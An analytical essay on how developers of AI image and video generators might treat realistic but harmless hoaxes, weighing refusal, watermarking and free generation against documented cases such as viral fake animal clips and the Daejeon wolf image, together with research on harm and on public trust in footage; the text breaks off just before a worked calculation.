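# How Image and Video Models Should Treat Harmless but Realistic Hoaxes

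## What a harmless realistic hoax is, and who can act on it

A realistic hoax is an image or video of something that did not happen, made or shared so that viewers may take it for real. Photographers and broadcasters staged such hoaxes long before artificial intelligence. Today anyone with access to an AI video generator can make one from a prompt of a few sentences describing the scene, and many show nothing worse than an animal doing something funny. These clips have no obvious victim, and the companies that train the generators have to decide whether to let them produce such clips and, if so, whether to mark them.

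The best-known example is an AI-generated video of rabbits bouncing on a garden trampoline at night, which the TikTok account @rachelthecatlovers posted on 27 July 2025. The caption began "Just checked the home security cam", mentioned "guest performers out back" and tagged Ring, a maker of doorbell and security cameras. Lead Stories' fact-check *FAKE Viral Security Camera Video Shows Bunnies Hopping On a Trampoline* (2025) recorded more than 57 million views in one day. Know Your Meme's entry *AI Bunnies Jumping on a Trampoline Video* reported 148.8 million after two days, and PetaPixel's *People Are Falling for an AI Video of Bunnies Bouncing* (2025) reported more than 200 million by 31 July.

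The video's faults are small. Lead Stories counted six rabbits at the start and five at the end, because about five seconds in, the one furthest from the camera jumps and melts into its neighbour. Another changes shape just before the clip stops. PetaPixel spotted a rabbit with two heads in the opening moments. *Is That Real?*, the State of Maryland's guide to fake wildlife videos, describes seven rabbits turning into six, so even people looking for errors disagreed about what the video showed. In heise online's *Bouncing rabbits on trampolines are AI-generated*, the writer had read that the rabbits' noses sink into the mat and still could not tell on the tenth viewing. The security-camera style does a good deal to hide the faults, since people expect such footage to be blurry.

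The clip became news because it fooled people who had thought they were immune to AI fakes, a generation described in 404 Media's *AI Bunnies on Trampoline Causing Crisis of Confidence on TikTok*. One viewer commented, "I'm getting scammed when I'm older", and over 923,000 people liked the comment within two days. Another, who had sent the clip to the family group chat, posted a video of themselves touching grass (internet slang for going outside to reconnect with reality) with the words "I thought I was better than this".

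### Three features

The rabbit clip has three separate features: it looks like a recording, the event it shows did not happen, and someone presented it as a record of that event.

Fiction lacks the last of these. A feature film may be convincing and untrue, but its audience has come for a story. Satire tends to be less realistic or to signal the joke in its caption. Novak (2026), in *This Is the Kind of Video Your Mom Will See*, describes a clip of a young man riding an elephant up a ramp and through stunts no elephant could manage, which a user of X posted with the line "Boomers gonna be praising Jesus over this one". With an earnest caption, the same clip would be a hoax on anyone who didn't notice that the stunts were physically impossible. A labelled demonstration can reuse a hoax unaltered. The Maryland guide discusses the trampoline rabbits clip and tells readers that it is fake, which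 turns it into teaching material.

Fraud has all three features, but it also has a target from whom the maker wants money or a password. The features therefore don't distinguish harmless hoaxes from harmful ones. A harmless hoax is a realistic hoax with no identifiable victim and no evident aim beyond amusement, art or attention. Its maker may still earn money from the attention. FlowingData (2025), quoting a Washington Post report, mentions a creator in Arizona who said he made $15,000 in commissions in three months after going viral with an AI kangaroo at an airport.

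Presentation is the hardest of the three to pin down because the caption is only part of it. In June 2025 an elderly Malaysian couple went looking for a cable car that existed only in an AI clip. Sarkar (2025) reports that the clip showed a woman with a microphone introducing the ride, and that the couple believed they had seen it on a local channel's news. When a user asks for a news reporter or the look of a home security camera, the model is being asked to supply part of the claim that the footage is genuine, and a developer can see that part in advance.

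### An older hoax, and what has changed

On 1 April 1957, the BBC's current affairs programme *Panorama* broadcast a three-minute film of a Swiss family picking spaghetti from trees. Richard Dimbleby, one of the most trusted broadcasters in Britain, narrated it seriously. The film passed as realistic because pasta was still exotic in 1950s Britain. An estimated eight million people watched, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss spaghetti hoax still the pick of the crop*, and hundreds telephoned, many of them wanting to grow their own. Newspapers disagreed over whether it was a great joke or a terrible hoax on the public, according to the BBC's *Is this the best April Fool's ever?*

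People have long made such hoaxes and argued about them, but making one used to take more work. Museum of Hoaxes' *The Swiss Spaghetti Harvest* lists a £100 budget, a cameraman on location at Lake Lugano and twenty pounds of homemade spaghetti, which the crew had to keep between damp cloths so that it would hang from the branches. An editor approved the idea. Dimbleby closed the programme by stressing that it was "this first day of April", and the BBC broadcast an explanation before it went off the air that night.

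With cheap generation, a realistic hoax no longer needs travel, a crew or an editor's approval, though a good one still takes patience. In *What it Takes to Make Viral AI Video Content*, an interview published by the video software company Kapwing, the maker of a series of viral Bigfoot clips says he pays $250 a month for a generator and may need up to 50 attempts for a shot with several characters. Hoaxes can also be copied quickly. One day after the trampoline rabbits appeared, another account posted its own version under nearly the same caption and got more than 352,200 likes in a day. By September 2026, fact-checkers were responding to whole genres of fake video. Lead Stories' *Videos Of Medical Robots Run Away From Reality* (2026) is part of a series of "prebunks", which warn readers about types of clips they are likely to see.

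### Harmless in what respect?

"Harmless" can describe what the picture shows, what its maker intended, or what happened afterwards. A developer that checks only the picture will sometimes be wrong about the outcome.

The clearest case is an AI image of an escaped wolf. On 8 April 2026, a two-year-old wolf named Neukgu dug out of a zoo in Daejeon, South Korea, and within hours a 40-year-old man posted an AI image of him trotting down a public street. Nothing in the image is objectionable, and officials said the man shared it "just for fun", according to Free Press Journal's *South Korean Man Arrested For Spreading AI Generated Image Of 'Escaped' Wolf*. But PetaPixel's *Man Arrested Over AI Image of Wolf That Escaped From Korean Zoo* (2026) reports that the search team moved its efforts because of the image, which also appeared in a press briefing and prompted an emergency text message to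 residents. The city government and major news outlets shared it too, according to The Star's *South Korea arrests man for spreading AI-generated image of escaped wolf* (2026). Neukgu stayed free for nine days, and police arrested the man. The same image would have been harmless a month earlier, when there was no search to misdirect.

A similar hoax disrupted trains in north-west England in December 2025, after a small earthquake. A picture that appeared to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster spread on social media, and Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains for about an hour and a half while it inspected the bridge. 1News (2025) reports that 32 services were delayed. When asked in Parliament what the government would do about such images, the rail minister Lord Hendy replied that Network Rail had treated this one like any unconfirmed report, such as a call from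 a member of the public (Parallel Parliament, *Railways*, 2025). His answer makes the hoax seem less exceptional, since railways had procedures for false alarms long before image generators, but the inspection still delayed trains.

The Malaysian cable car hoax involved no emergency. The clip advertised a pleasant day out, and the couple travelled more than 300 kilometres for it before a hotel worker told them the truth, according to Asia News Network's *Elderly duo travel across Malaysia for cable car ride seen in clip* (2025). The hoax harmed them, though only mildly, and no reviewer could have identified them beforehand.

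Maryland's guide argues that seemingly innocuous animal fakes may teach people the wrong thing about dangerous wildlife, and that this could lead to a death. This is plausible, since someone who has watched a fake video of a grizzly licking a kitten may misjudge a real bear. But the guide doesn't identify anyone hurt by such a video. Its closest example is the danger from AI-written mushroom guides, which people consult for instructions. Cases like the wolf and the cable car show that a hoax intended to be harmless can cause harm, but we would need to count cases to know how often this happens.

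### From requester to reposter

What people can do about a hoax depends on what they know when they receive the file. A viral AI clip from May 2025, which shows a small kangaroo at an airport departure gate holding its boarding pass while two people argue, is a good example because its maker did not pretend it was real. As the requester, the anonymous artist behind the Instagram account Infinite Unreality knew that the scene was invented and why he wanted it.

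The next party that can act is the developer, the company or group that trains the model and sets the rules for its use. Its system receives the text of the request and can refuse it or mark the resulting file. At that point there is no caption or audience, but the developer knows for certain that the footage is synthetic, which everyone who handles or sees it later may dispute.

The requester then posted the clip himself. PetaPixel's *AI Video of Emotional Support Kangaroo on a Plane Fools Everyone* (2025) gives his caption as "No kangaroos on the plane". The Quint found that he had shared the clip with Instagram's "AI Info" tag, and Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows 'Emotional Support Kangaroo' Denied Entry to Plane* (2025) quotes the account's description, "Your Daily Dose of Unreality". On Instagram, the clip arguably lacked the third feature of a hoax.

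A platform can see the account's history, the post's current view count, and any declaration by the poster that the content is AI-generated. It can label the post as AI-generated, limit its reach, or remove it. But it can only guess whether the content came from AI if there is no declaration or readable mark in the file.

The account Drama Alert then posted the clip on X as "Emotional support kangaroo rejected entry to plane", leaving out that it was made with AI, Daily Dot notes. This is re-captioning, which means reposting an existing image or video with a new claim about what it shows. PetaPixel counted 74 million views for that post. Complex reports that X flagged it as AI only after the fact. Black Dot Research's *Does this video show an "emotional support" kangaroo waiting to board* rated the story false but noted that the original came with no claim that it was real. The reposters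 had introduced the deception, knowingly or not. The maker still got death threats, he told Waite (2025) in *Infinite Unreality*.

The viewer has the least information, with only a picture, a caption and perhaps some comments to judge by. The kangaroo clip contained clues, since the people in it speak no existing language and the lettering on the boarding pass is gibberish. But Complex found it much more convincing with the sound off. A viewer can search for the original or decline to share the hoax, and a viewer who shares it becomes a reposter.

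Viewers also don't all get the same information. In October 2026, a Facebook clip of gymnasts building an enormous human pyramid in ten seconds carried an "AI content" label only in certain parts of the world, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Gymnasts Forming Very Tall Human Pyramid In 10 Seconds* (2026). The same day, the site checked a clip of a police officer freeing a bear cub from a highway barrier. OpenAI's Verify tool found an invisible watermark in it, a pattern that a detector can find, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026). Viewers who ran the tool could have found this proof that the clip was AI-generated.

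### Refuse, mark or make freely

A developer can refuse a request for a video of rabbits on a trampoline, make the clip with a mark showing its origin, or make it without the mark.

Refusal is the only response that keeps the system from producing the clip, but the developer has to choose it when it knows least about how anyone will use the file. The same prompt could come from a prankster, a film-maker, or a wildlife agency that needs a teaching example. Marking the clip postpones the judgement about its use. The developer records what it knows in the picture or the file, visibly or invisibly, and relies on the mark lasting through reposts and on somebody reading it. Making the clip freely leaves its presentation to the poster, who writes the caption, but discards the one thing known for certain, which is that the clip was generated.

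How much control these measures give the developer depends on where the model runs. A hosted service runs on computers that the developer or its partners control, so the developer can screen each request, mark each file and close accounts. It can also tighten its rules the same day that a real event, such as a wolf's escape, calls for it. An open-weight model can be downloaded and run by anyone, and the developer cannot see those users' prompts or recall their copies. The developer can train the model to avoid certain scenes and release it with a marking step switched on, but users can retrain the model and, if the marking step is separate code, delete it.

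A hosted service that refuses to generate the rabbits therefore makes them harder to produce but doesn't prevent them. Some of the people who wanted them will give up, but others will use an open-weight model, and their output may well carry no mark.

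## How often such fakes turn out to be harmless

The closest thing to a count is a study that the fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster completed in 2026 for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches the risks of AI. *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* covers 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered content, including videos, manipulated images, fabricated audio and false statements from chatbots. People across the UK saw this content tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026.

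The researchers judged that 94 of the 112 items (83.9%) would give anyone who believed them a substantively false or misleading understanding. The other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. They also judged that 46 items (41.1%) had substantive potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as unrest, financial loss or damage to health. The remaining 66 (58.9%) had very limited or no such potential.

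The figure of 66 makes AI fakes look slightly more harmless than they are, because it includes the 18 narrowly inaccurate items, which assessors using this method always record as having no potential for harm. A realistic hoax misleads whoever believes it, so the 94 misleading items are a better comparison. Of those, 46 had potential for specific harm and 48 did not.

Most of the possible harms had no particular victim. One item could have several outcomes, and the study's total was 58. Of these, 39 could affect a large part of society or all of it, for instance through unrest or changed attitudes to climate policy. Ten could affect members of a specific community, eight could affect scattered individuals, such as people who fall for a scam, and one could affect a specific person. A developer who finds no identifiable victim in a request therefore hasn't ruled out most of these harms.

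### How the model scores a fake

The study uses a harm-risk model developed at Westminster by Peter Cunliffe-Jones, a former journalist and the founder of the fact-checking organisation Africa Check. He examined 250 false or misleading claims, comparing those that had contributed to harm with similar ones that had not. *Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) defines harms as "objectively verifiable substantive injuries" to the interests of a person, a group or society. Neither a false belief alone nor a passing emotional reaction qualifies. Assessors also need evidence that claims of the same kind have led to such harm before, and that the conditions for it exist in the current case.

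They then ask three questions in order, starting with whether the claim gives people who believe it a substantively false understanding. A news report that names the wrong type of plane in a crash is only narrowly inaccurate, because readers still learn that a plane crashed and why. The clip of rabbits on a trampoline is substantively false, since the event never happened.

If the claim is substantively false, the assessor asks whether enough people believe it to cause the harm in question. A damaging consumer boycott needs thousands of believers, but a single believer attacked the Washington restaurant at the centre of the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory. Comments and real-world behaviour are the best evidence of belief. Without them, the assessor considers how plausible the claim is, how easy it is to take in, whether it repeats a familiar story, how strongly it affects people emotionally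 and how credible its source appears. A few harms don't require belief. For example, a false story can distress someone traumatised by earlier events.

The last question is whether believers have the capacity and the motivation to act. The trampoline rabbits clip doesn't meet this test, because the people who believed it, however many there were, could do little except share it. The Malaysian couple who went looking for the cable car had both the means and a reason to go. Assessors also consider what believers might do later if they keep seeing similar claims, so they can count a clip as a small contribution to a harm it would never cause alone.

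Much of this evidence doesn't exist when a user asks a model for a video, because there is no audience yet. Even fact-checkers, who can observe an audience, treat their early judgements as provisional. *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims*, published by Westminster's media research institute, CAMRI, describes how Full Fact, Africa Check and the news agency AFP used the predictive model in a 2024 trial. The fact-checkers answered seven questions when choosing which claims to check and another 14 after finishing the check, whereas a developer has to decide before either stage.

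### Reading the percentages

The study's 41% figure for dangerous AI fakes covers only those that fact-checkers chose to check, and they tend to choose claims that look harmful or are spreading fast. The dataset, which Full Fact describes as a snapshot, omits the many AI clips that nobody thought worth checking. This probably raises the share of harmful items, though perhaps by less than one would expect, since fact-checkers have other reasons to take on a claim. CAMRI, for example, mentions using inconsequential but viral claims to teach people about misinformation.

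The dataset also mixes cases that a developer would handle under different rules, such as scams, which have a target, and chatbot statements, which involve no footage. The headline percentages pool all of these cases, so they don't give a rate for harmless hoaxes.

In many cases, a "substantive potential" for harm is a forecast. Cunliffe-Jones says the model's predictions still need to be independently compared with real outcomes. The doctoral researchers from the University of Wisconsin-Madison who studied the 2024 trial found that applying the model consistently across people and organisations was difficult. Full Fact helped develop the tools used in that trial, so it isn't an independent judge of them. With 112 items, changing one verdict moves the result by almost a percentage point.

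If the set leans towards harmful material, and more than half of it still had little or no potential for specific harm, then most clips like the trampoline one are probably harmless in the model's sense, meaning that they mislead people who then do nothing that hurts anyone. We can't tell from the study whether the proportion is 90% or 99.9%.

The model also leaves out the time fact-checkers spend on even the silliest fakes. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. Time spent establishing that a shark was never in a canal can't be spent on a false medical claim. Assessors also record every substantively false item as giving people slightly more reason to distrust information, an effect that is better judged across many clips than one at a time.

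The practical problem for developers is recognizing the minority of fakes that do cause harm when a user requests them. Whether these requests look different from the rest depends on how the harm comes about.

### A new caption on an old clip

People can turn an openly artificial clip into a hoax by re-captioning it long after it was made. An AI video of a mushroom cloud had been circulating since 2025. By late October 2026, people were sharing it with false claims about Ukrainian military losses, according to Full Fact's *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026).

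A milder example is an AI clip of a cargo ship disappearing under a giant wave. An Instagram account that covers AI posted an early copy on 14 March 2026, with an AI label and a caption saying it was AI-generated. On 5 October an X account posted the clip with a remark about how anyone had crossed "this ocean with medieval technology". Lead Stories could not identify the original creator (*FAKE Video Shows A Ship Swamped By A Massive Wave*, 2026). To establish that the clip was fake, it relied on the labelled older copies and on two detection tools, which rated the clip 81.1% and 99% likely to be AI-generated.

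The X post does not explicitly say that the footage is real, and a viewer who believes it gets an exaggerated idea of waves, which seems unlikely to cause harm. Someone who believes the mushroom cloud video is misinformed about a war, which matters more, but Cunliffe-Jones does not count a false belief as harm in itself.

Realistic hoaxes are riskier during an emergency. In late July 2025, an 8.8 magnitude earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula led to tsunami warnings in several countries. Full Fact's *Footage showing tsunami engulfing Russian towns is AI-generated* examined a compilation of ten clips with more than 12,000 likes on Instagram. At least four had already appeared in a video that falsely claimed to show flash floods in Texas. The real waves did much less damage than people expected from the warnings, and the Russian government reported no deaths.

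Fake tsunami footage also spread in the Philippines. VERA Files' *AI-GENERATED videos spread after major Russia quake* (2025) traced the clips to two YouTube channels and an Instagram page that all disclose their use of AI. Facebook users' reposts drew a total of 3.6 million views. Neither fact-check mentions anyone who fled or stayed put because of a fake clip. But people near a coast under a tsunami warning have the capacity and motivation to act on what they see, so the model would predict harm here.

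The same thing happened in June 2025, during the conflict between Iran and Israel. AAP's *US strikes on Iran spark fresh wave of disinformation* describes a Facebook video of smoke and fire, supposedly from an American attack on an Iranian nuclear site. It came from a TikTok user who regularly posts AI videos of explosions, and the original was clearly labeled "AI-generated". Someone had debunked it on X before the strikes. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM examined another clip, which showed a mushroom cloud over skyscrapers and was shared as an Iranian missile attack on an American airbase in Qatar. The logo of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, was faintly visible in the corner.

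The developer of the model behind the mushroom cloud could not have known that somebody would attach the clip to Ukraine a year or so later, but the general risk is much easier to foresee. A clip of an explosion or a flood with no landmarks can be passed off as footage of whatever war or storm comes next. In November 2026, somebody presented a clip of large waves as a scene from Gordon's Bay in South Africa, although an earlier copy on TikTok carried the platform's AI label, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows 'Powerful Waves' Hitting Gordon's Bay, South Africa* (2026).

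I doubt that refusing to generate any generic disaster footage would achieve much. Film-makers want explosions too, and people who re-caption clips can use real material instead, such as a picture of a city burning in an earlier war. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports Full Fact's warning that misleading use of genuine information is more common than outright fabrication.

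### False beliefs about nature

Some clips mislead even when nobody changes the caption. In one AI video, a house cat chases a leopard out of a back garden. The clip earned over a million likes and more than 15,000 shares, and researchers at the University of Córdoba in Spain use it as a prominent example in a *Conservation Biology* study. According to New Atlas' *Bunnies on a trampoline?*, they argue that AI wildlife videos distort people's understanding of how rare an animal is, how it behaves and where it belongs.

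The fear is that fake wildlife clips could eventually affect conservation policy. A child watches a clip of a crocodile playing with a raccoon, the platform recommends more like it, and nobody corrects the impression. With repetition, the scenes start to feel normal, vulnerable species seem common, and dangerous ones seem gentle. The public then sees less reason to protect threatened animals or habitats. In the harm-risk model, this is a cumulative harm, which depends on people seeing many such clips over time.

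Each step is plausible, but there is little evidence for the whole sequence. The likes and shares show how widely the leopard clip spread, but many of the people who liked it may have known it was fake or not cared. New Atlas mentions no measurement of what viewers believed before or after watching. Rocío Serrano, who co-wrote the study, points to an earlier project which found that young children knew little about their local wildlife. That suggests children have little knowledge to test a fake against, but it doesn't show that fakes are the cause. Researchers could settle some of this fairly cheaply by showing AI clips to one group and real clips to another, then asking both groups how common leopards are.

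A realistic clip can be mistaken for a recording, unlike the cartoons that have shown friendly predators for generations without obvious damage to conservation. It can also include details that give viewers a more precise false belief, such as the boat that viral AI videos of whales often show beside the animal for scale. In October 2026, Lead Stories published a general warning about such whale videos, *AI-Generated Videos Of Ships Encountering Whales Are Digital Fisherman's Tales* (2026).

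Some clips make nature look dangerous. Lead Stories' *FAKE Security Camera Video Shows A Large Bull Shark Near Dock* (2026) is about a fake video of a shark splashing in a canal in Cape Coral, Florida, while a pet dog barks. The creator had labelled the clip as AI on TikTok and Facebook, and Meta had labelled it on Instagram. A resident who believed it anyway might keep their dog away from the water, which would do no harm.

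A developer could foresee the false belief in all of these cases, because the prompt describes it. For example, a user might ask for a house cat chasing a leopard out of a garden, which is unlikely to happen in real life. Any harm, though, comes from thousands of clips made with many models, so refusing this one would make no measurable difference. A rule strict enough to reduce that harm would have to cover nearly all realistic footage of animals doing unusual things, including rabbits on a trampoline. The Córdoba researchers instead recommend clear labels, better oversight by platforms and more education about how people make these clips.

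### Wasted journeys and public resources

The best evidence of harm comes from hoaxes that gave people a reason to act: the Malaysian cable car, the damaged railway bridge in Lancaster and the escaped wolf in Daejeon. People can measure the harm from these in hours lost and kilometres travelled, but they can't measure a shift in attitudes to leopards that way.

Very few people had to believe these hoaxes for them to do damage, and Network Rail didn't strictly have to believe the picture at all. Cunliffe-Jones observes that people act on a claim when they think it is true or sufficiently likely to be true. A railway will act on even a small chance that a bridge is broken, because running a train onto it would be far worse than delaying the train. Fire brigades, coastguards and police search teams are in the same position. A hoax that concerns them can cause disruption even if nearly everyone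 who sees it has doubts, so obvious flaws in the picture are less of a safeguard than they would be elsewhere.

The harm was easier to foresee in the bridge case than in the other two. Anyone who makes a realistic picture of serious damage to a particular railway bridge just after an earthquake can expect that someone will have to inspect the bridge. A developer could expect the same if the request named the bridge or included a photograph of it. But if the user asked only for a crumbling stone bridge and added the name Lancaster when posting the picture, the developer would have had no warning.

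It was a fair guess that some viewers would set out to visit the cable car, though nobody could have predicted which ones. The video showed a presenter with a microphone introducing a new ride, which is the standard form of a travel report, and such reports make people want to visit. A developer could reduce the risk without refusing the scene, for instance by putting a visible notice on realistic promotions for attractions that don't exist.

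The man who posted the wolf image knew about the escape, since that was the point of the joke. The image generator would have needed up-to-date local news to connect a wolf on a street with a search that had begun hours earlier. A hosted service could in principle check for this, but it would have to quickly cover every missing animal, flood warning and gas leak in the world. The user was in a far better position than the developer to foresee the problem.

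### Everyday scenes with a hostile message

In early December 2026, people shared a video in which a woman appears to argue that churches should stop ringing their bells on Sunday mornings because the noise disturbs Muslims. The woman and her complaint are AI-generated, according to Full Fact's *Fake video of woman complaining about church bells was made with AI* (2026). Without the sound, the video contains little for an image filter to flag. Viewers who believe the clip may conclude that Muslims are trying to silence churches, and may resent them for it.

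This video is a borderline case of a "harmless hoax". It has no individual victim, and its maker may have wanted only attention, but its obvious target is a religious group. The Full Fact and Westminster study lists abuse of Muslims among the possible outcomes for specific communities, and changes in social and political attitudes as one of its eight fields of harm. One video about bells will rarely have a visible effect by itself, but it may confirm a story some viewers have already heard many times, and repetition helps make a claim more credible.

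The target can also be an industry. Full Fact's *Video showing cruise ship spilling waste into the sea isn’t real* quotes Facebook users who believed an AI clip was real, called it "disgusting" and wanted the ship's owners to face "triple fines". A similar clip shows a nonexistent ship, the *Grand Aurelian*. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows 'Grand Aurelian' Cruise Ship Dumping Waste Into Ocean* (2026) traced it to an April 2026 TikTok post that the creator had labelled as AI-generated. Someone later shared it on Threads with a comment about why the planet is being destroyed. Because the ship is invented, it has no owner to fine, and brief anger doesn't meet the model's definition of harm. But viewers who see many such clips may come to believe that cruise lines routinely dump waste, and some will want laws based on that belief. If cruise lines do pollute the sea, fake evidence also makes it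 easier for them to dismiss real evidence.

Of all these harms, the one from the church bells video was probably the easiest to foresee when the video was generated, if the user supplied the woman's lines or told the model what she should complain about. The developer then has the hostile part of the hoax in writing. It could allow a video of a woman who says the bells wake her baby and look more closely at one of a woman who says they offend Muslims, although the two videos would look almost identical. It would still have to allow for a satirist or playwright who wants the second version for good reasons. And if a user generates a silent clip of a woman outside a church, then adds the voice with another company's tool, the video model's developer never sees the complaint.

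## Whether harmless fakes lower trust in real footage

Someone who learns that the trampoline rabbits were fake loses little, but may be slower to believe the next clip, even if it is real. If this happens to enough people, hoaxes with no direct victim could still make footage less useful to everyone as evidence of real events. This objection applies to even the silliest clips, because it doesn't depend on any single clip causing direct harm.

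The more fakes there are, the riskier it is to believe a clip. Experiments on whether people respond by rejecting real footage have had less clear results.

### The arithmetic of believing a clip

Suppose a viewer judges every clip in a feed to be either genuine or fake. Call the share of fakes in the feed f, the rate at which the viewer accepts real clips h, and the rate at which the viewer accepts fakes a. The chance that a clip the viewer judged genuine really is genuine is:

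(1−f)h / ((1−f)h + fa)

The top of the fraction is the share of all clips that are real and accepted. The bottom adds the fakes that got through.

A viewer who accepts 80% of real clips and 50% of fakes has h = 0.8 and a = 0.5. If 1% of all clips are fake, about 99% of the clips this viewer accepts are real. That share falls to 79% if 30% of clips are fake, and to 62% if half are. It falls because there are more fakes to accept, even though the viewer's judgement is no worse.

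When fakes are rare, the ability to spot them hardly improves a viewer's accuracy. If 1% of clips were fake, someone who believed every clip would be right 99% of the time. If half were fake, that person would be right half the time, and a viewer could do better only by telling real clips from fake ones.

The value of f is hard to estimate because fact-checkers don't check a random sample of what people watch. It also varies between kinds of footage. Fakes may be common among funny animal videos and very rare in the evening news, and a viewer who knows this can become wary of doorbell-camera wildlife and still believe broadcast footage of a flood. In that case, harmless hoaxes mostly lower trust in videos of the same kind. This is unfortunate for people who film real animals doing unusual things, but society can tolerate it. The damage spreads only if viewers lump different kinds of footage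 together and doubt the flood footage because of fake animal videos.

One more hoax also makes no measurable difference to f. We can't use the formula to decide whether its maker is to blame for such a tiny contribution, because that is a moral question.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

A viewer who has been fooled can react in two ways, and only one helps. The unhelpful reaction is blanket suspicion, where the viewer trusts all clips less. Suppose half of the clips are fake and the viewer from the example becomes half as likely to believe any clip, so that h, the chance of believing a real one, falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and a, the chance of believing a fake, falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The viewer now believes fewer fakes but rejects 60% of real footage, up from 20%. The chance that a believed clip is genuine stays at 62% because both rates fell by the same proportion.

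If the viewer instead learns what fakes look like, so that a falls to 0.1 and h stays at 0.8, the chance rises to 89% and the viewer still accepts real footage as often as before. To distinguish this better discrimination from blanket suspicion, researchers have to test people on real clips as well as fakes, because people accept fewer fakes in both cases.

The difference between spotting fakes and doubting all footage matters most to people who have genuine footage and need others to believe it. Someone who filmed a crime on a phone, for example, gains nothing from viewers who have learned to doubt everything.

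Some loss of trust is justified. If fakes have become more common and more convincing, a viewer who believes clips as readily as before is making a mistake. The loss of trust caused by harmless hoaxes is damaging only if people overreact to them, or if there are so many that even a sensible viewer has to stop using footage as evidence.

### What a recording is worth

The philosopher Don Fallis argues that a video carries information about an event to the extent that people are more likely to see such a video if the event happened than if it didn't. Before image generators, realistic footage of rabbits bouncing on a trampoline was hard to make without filming real rabbits. Now a model can generate it from a few sentences of text, so such footage is weaker evidence that the event happened. Even if no fake fools them, viewers who protect themselves by withholding belief learn less from real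 videos. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), an article about evidence before the International Criminal Court, credits Fallis with the point that deepfakes (synthetic videos or recordings of people) weaken ordinary trust as well as adding falsehoods.

Regina Rini, also a philosopher, argues that recordings help keep testimony honest. People learn about most events from what others tell them. A recording can settle a dispute over what somebody said or did, and speakers who know that a recording might exist have a reason to be accurate. If people stop trusting recordings, testimony loses this check. The trampoline rabbit video contradicts nobody's testimony, so it can matter to Rini's argument only by adding to a general belief that any recording may be synthetic.

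Joshua Habgood-Coote thinks this kind of alarm overstates the role of technology. People staged and doctored photographs long before computers, and photographs were still useful as evidence because there were norms for making, publishing and checking them. On this view, trust depends more on the source than on the image itself. For example, viewers who believed the BBC's spaghetti harvest hoax did so partly because they trusted its narrator, Richard Dimbleby.

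Some evidence from Sudan suggests that people do judge this way. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2026) studied the most-liked comments on posts about the country's civil war. In March 2024, an Israeli news presenter posted a voice recording in which the head of Sudan's army seemed to discuss plans against civilians. Investigators found that the recording was AI-generated. Of 106 comments, 82.1% expressed distrust of the post and 9.4% expressed trust. Among the reasons for distrust, 37% concerned the source's reputation or motives, 19.2% concerned factual problems with the story, and only 10.3% concerned AI. In another 16.4%, commenters accepted the recording but disputed the presenter's account of it.

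The commenters were mostly right about the recording, but their reasons were weak. One accused the presenter and his "fellow Jewish media friends" of supporting the other side's crimes. Others backed the army. People who reason like this would have rejected a genuine recording just as quickly, so judging a recording by its source can be another form of blanket suspicion.

Doubting footage can also be a sensible habit. In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on synthetic images up to October 2026 and concluded that even a reliable record of where a file came from does not verify the event it shows. They want people to seek independent confirmation before they base a decision with serious consequences on an image. Someone who sees an image of a flood, for example, would check who else reported it instead of zooming in on the water to look for signs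 of fakery.

Habgood-Coote's reply is less reassuring about footage from strangers, who don't have a broadcaster's reputation to lose. A phone video of an arrest may come from an unknown account, as the rabbit video did. Harmless hoaxes imitate this kind of footage, including doorbell-camera recordings and shaky phone videos. If they lower trust in anything beyond videos of cute animals, it is most likely to be eyewitness video.

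### How well people tell real from fake

Several recent experiments give measured values for h and a, and some of them used content about as harmless as the rabbits.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips of nature, film scenes and historical footage. The clips lasted about ten seconds and had no sound, so participants couldn't rely on clues like the gibberish speech in the kangaroo clip. They correctly judged 64% of the real clips to be real. They identified 79% of the clips made by animating a still picture as AI-generated, but only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 made from a text prompt, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

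Participants accepted only about 48% of the real nature footage as real, the lowest rate for any category of real clips. Fake animal videos may have contributed to this by making people suspicious of nature clips in general, but nobody tested the same people before such fakes became common. The real clips also came from stock and archive collections, whose polished scenery may look artificial anyway.

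Participants in Sarfraz and colleagues' study labelled 36% of the real clips and about 57% of the AI ones "AI-generated", or roughly 47% overall, when half the clips were actually AI-generated. These averages don't really support the researchers' view that people have a general bias towards calling clips synthetic. The excess suspicion seems confined to nature scenes.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested 136 people on the kind of pictures that appear in small disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and parcels on doorsteps. Each person judged ten real and ten AI-generated images. Excluding the few "unsure" answers, they judged 35.8% of the real photographs to be fake and 34.6% of the fakes to be real. Detection varied widely by generator. Participants caught 93% of the images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image,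 which is no better than guessing.

The errors also depended on the subject. People rejected 51.3% of real receipts and missed 43.1% of fake pictures of damaged electronics. Across the ten categories, people tended to miss fewer fakes where they rejected more real images. This suggests that people are more suspicious of some kinds of picture than others, which is some reason to think that distrust of animal clips might not spread to other footage.

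In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) made the task harder. They compressed videos, including crime, disaster and war footage, to imitate reposting on several platforms, and cropped some or changed their speed. In a test of 22 clips, 225 people recognized 66.9% of the real ones and 44.5% of the fakes. Their overall accuracy was 54.7%, almost exactly what they would have scored by calling every clip fake. The 13 AI specialists among them did no better than the undergraduates.

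People did somewhat better with harmless physics demonstrations and professional videos. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) reports a mean accuracy of 66.4% for these clips. Participants again made mistakes in both directions, taking real clips for AI in 15.5% of all judgements and AI clips for real in 18.1%.

Putting these rates into the formula gives the chance that a clip or photograph is genuine once a typical participant has judged it so:

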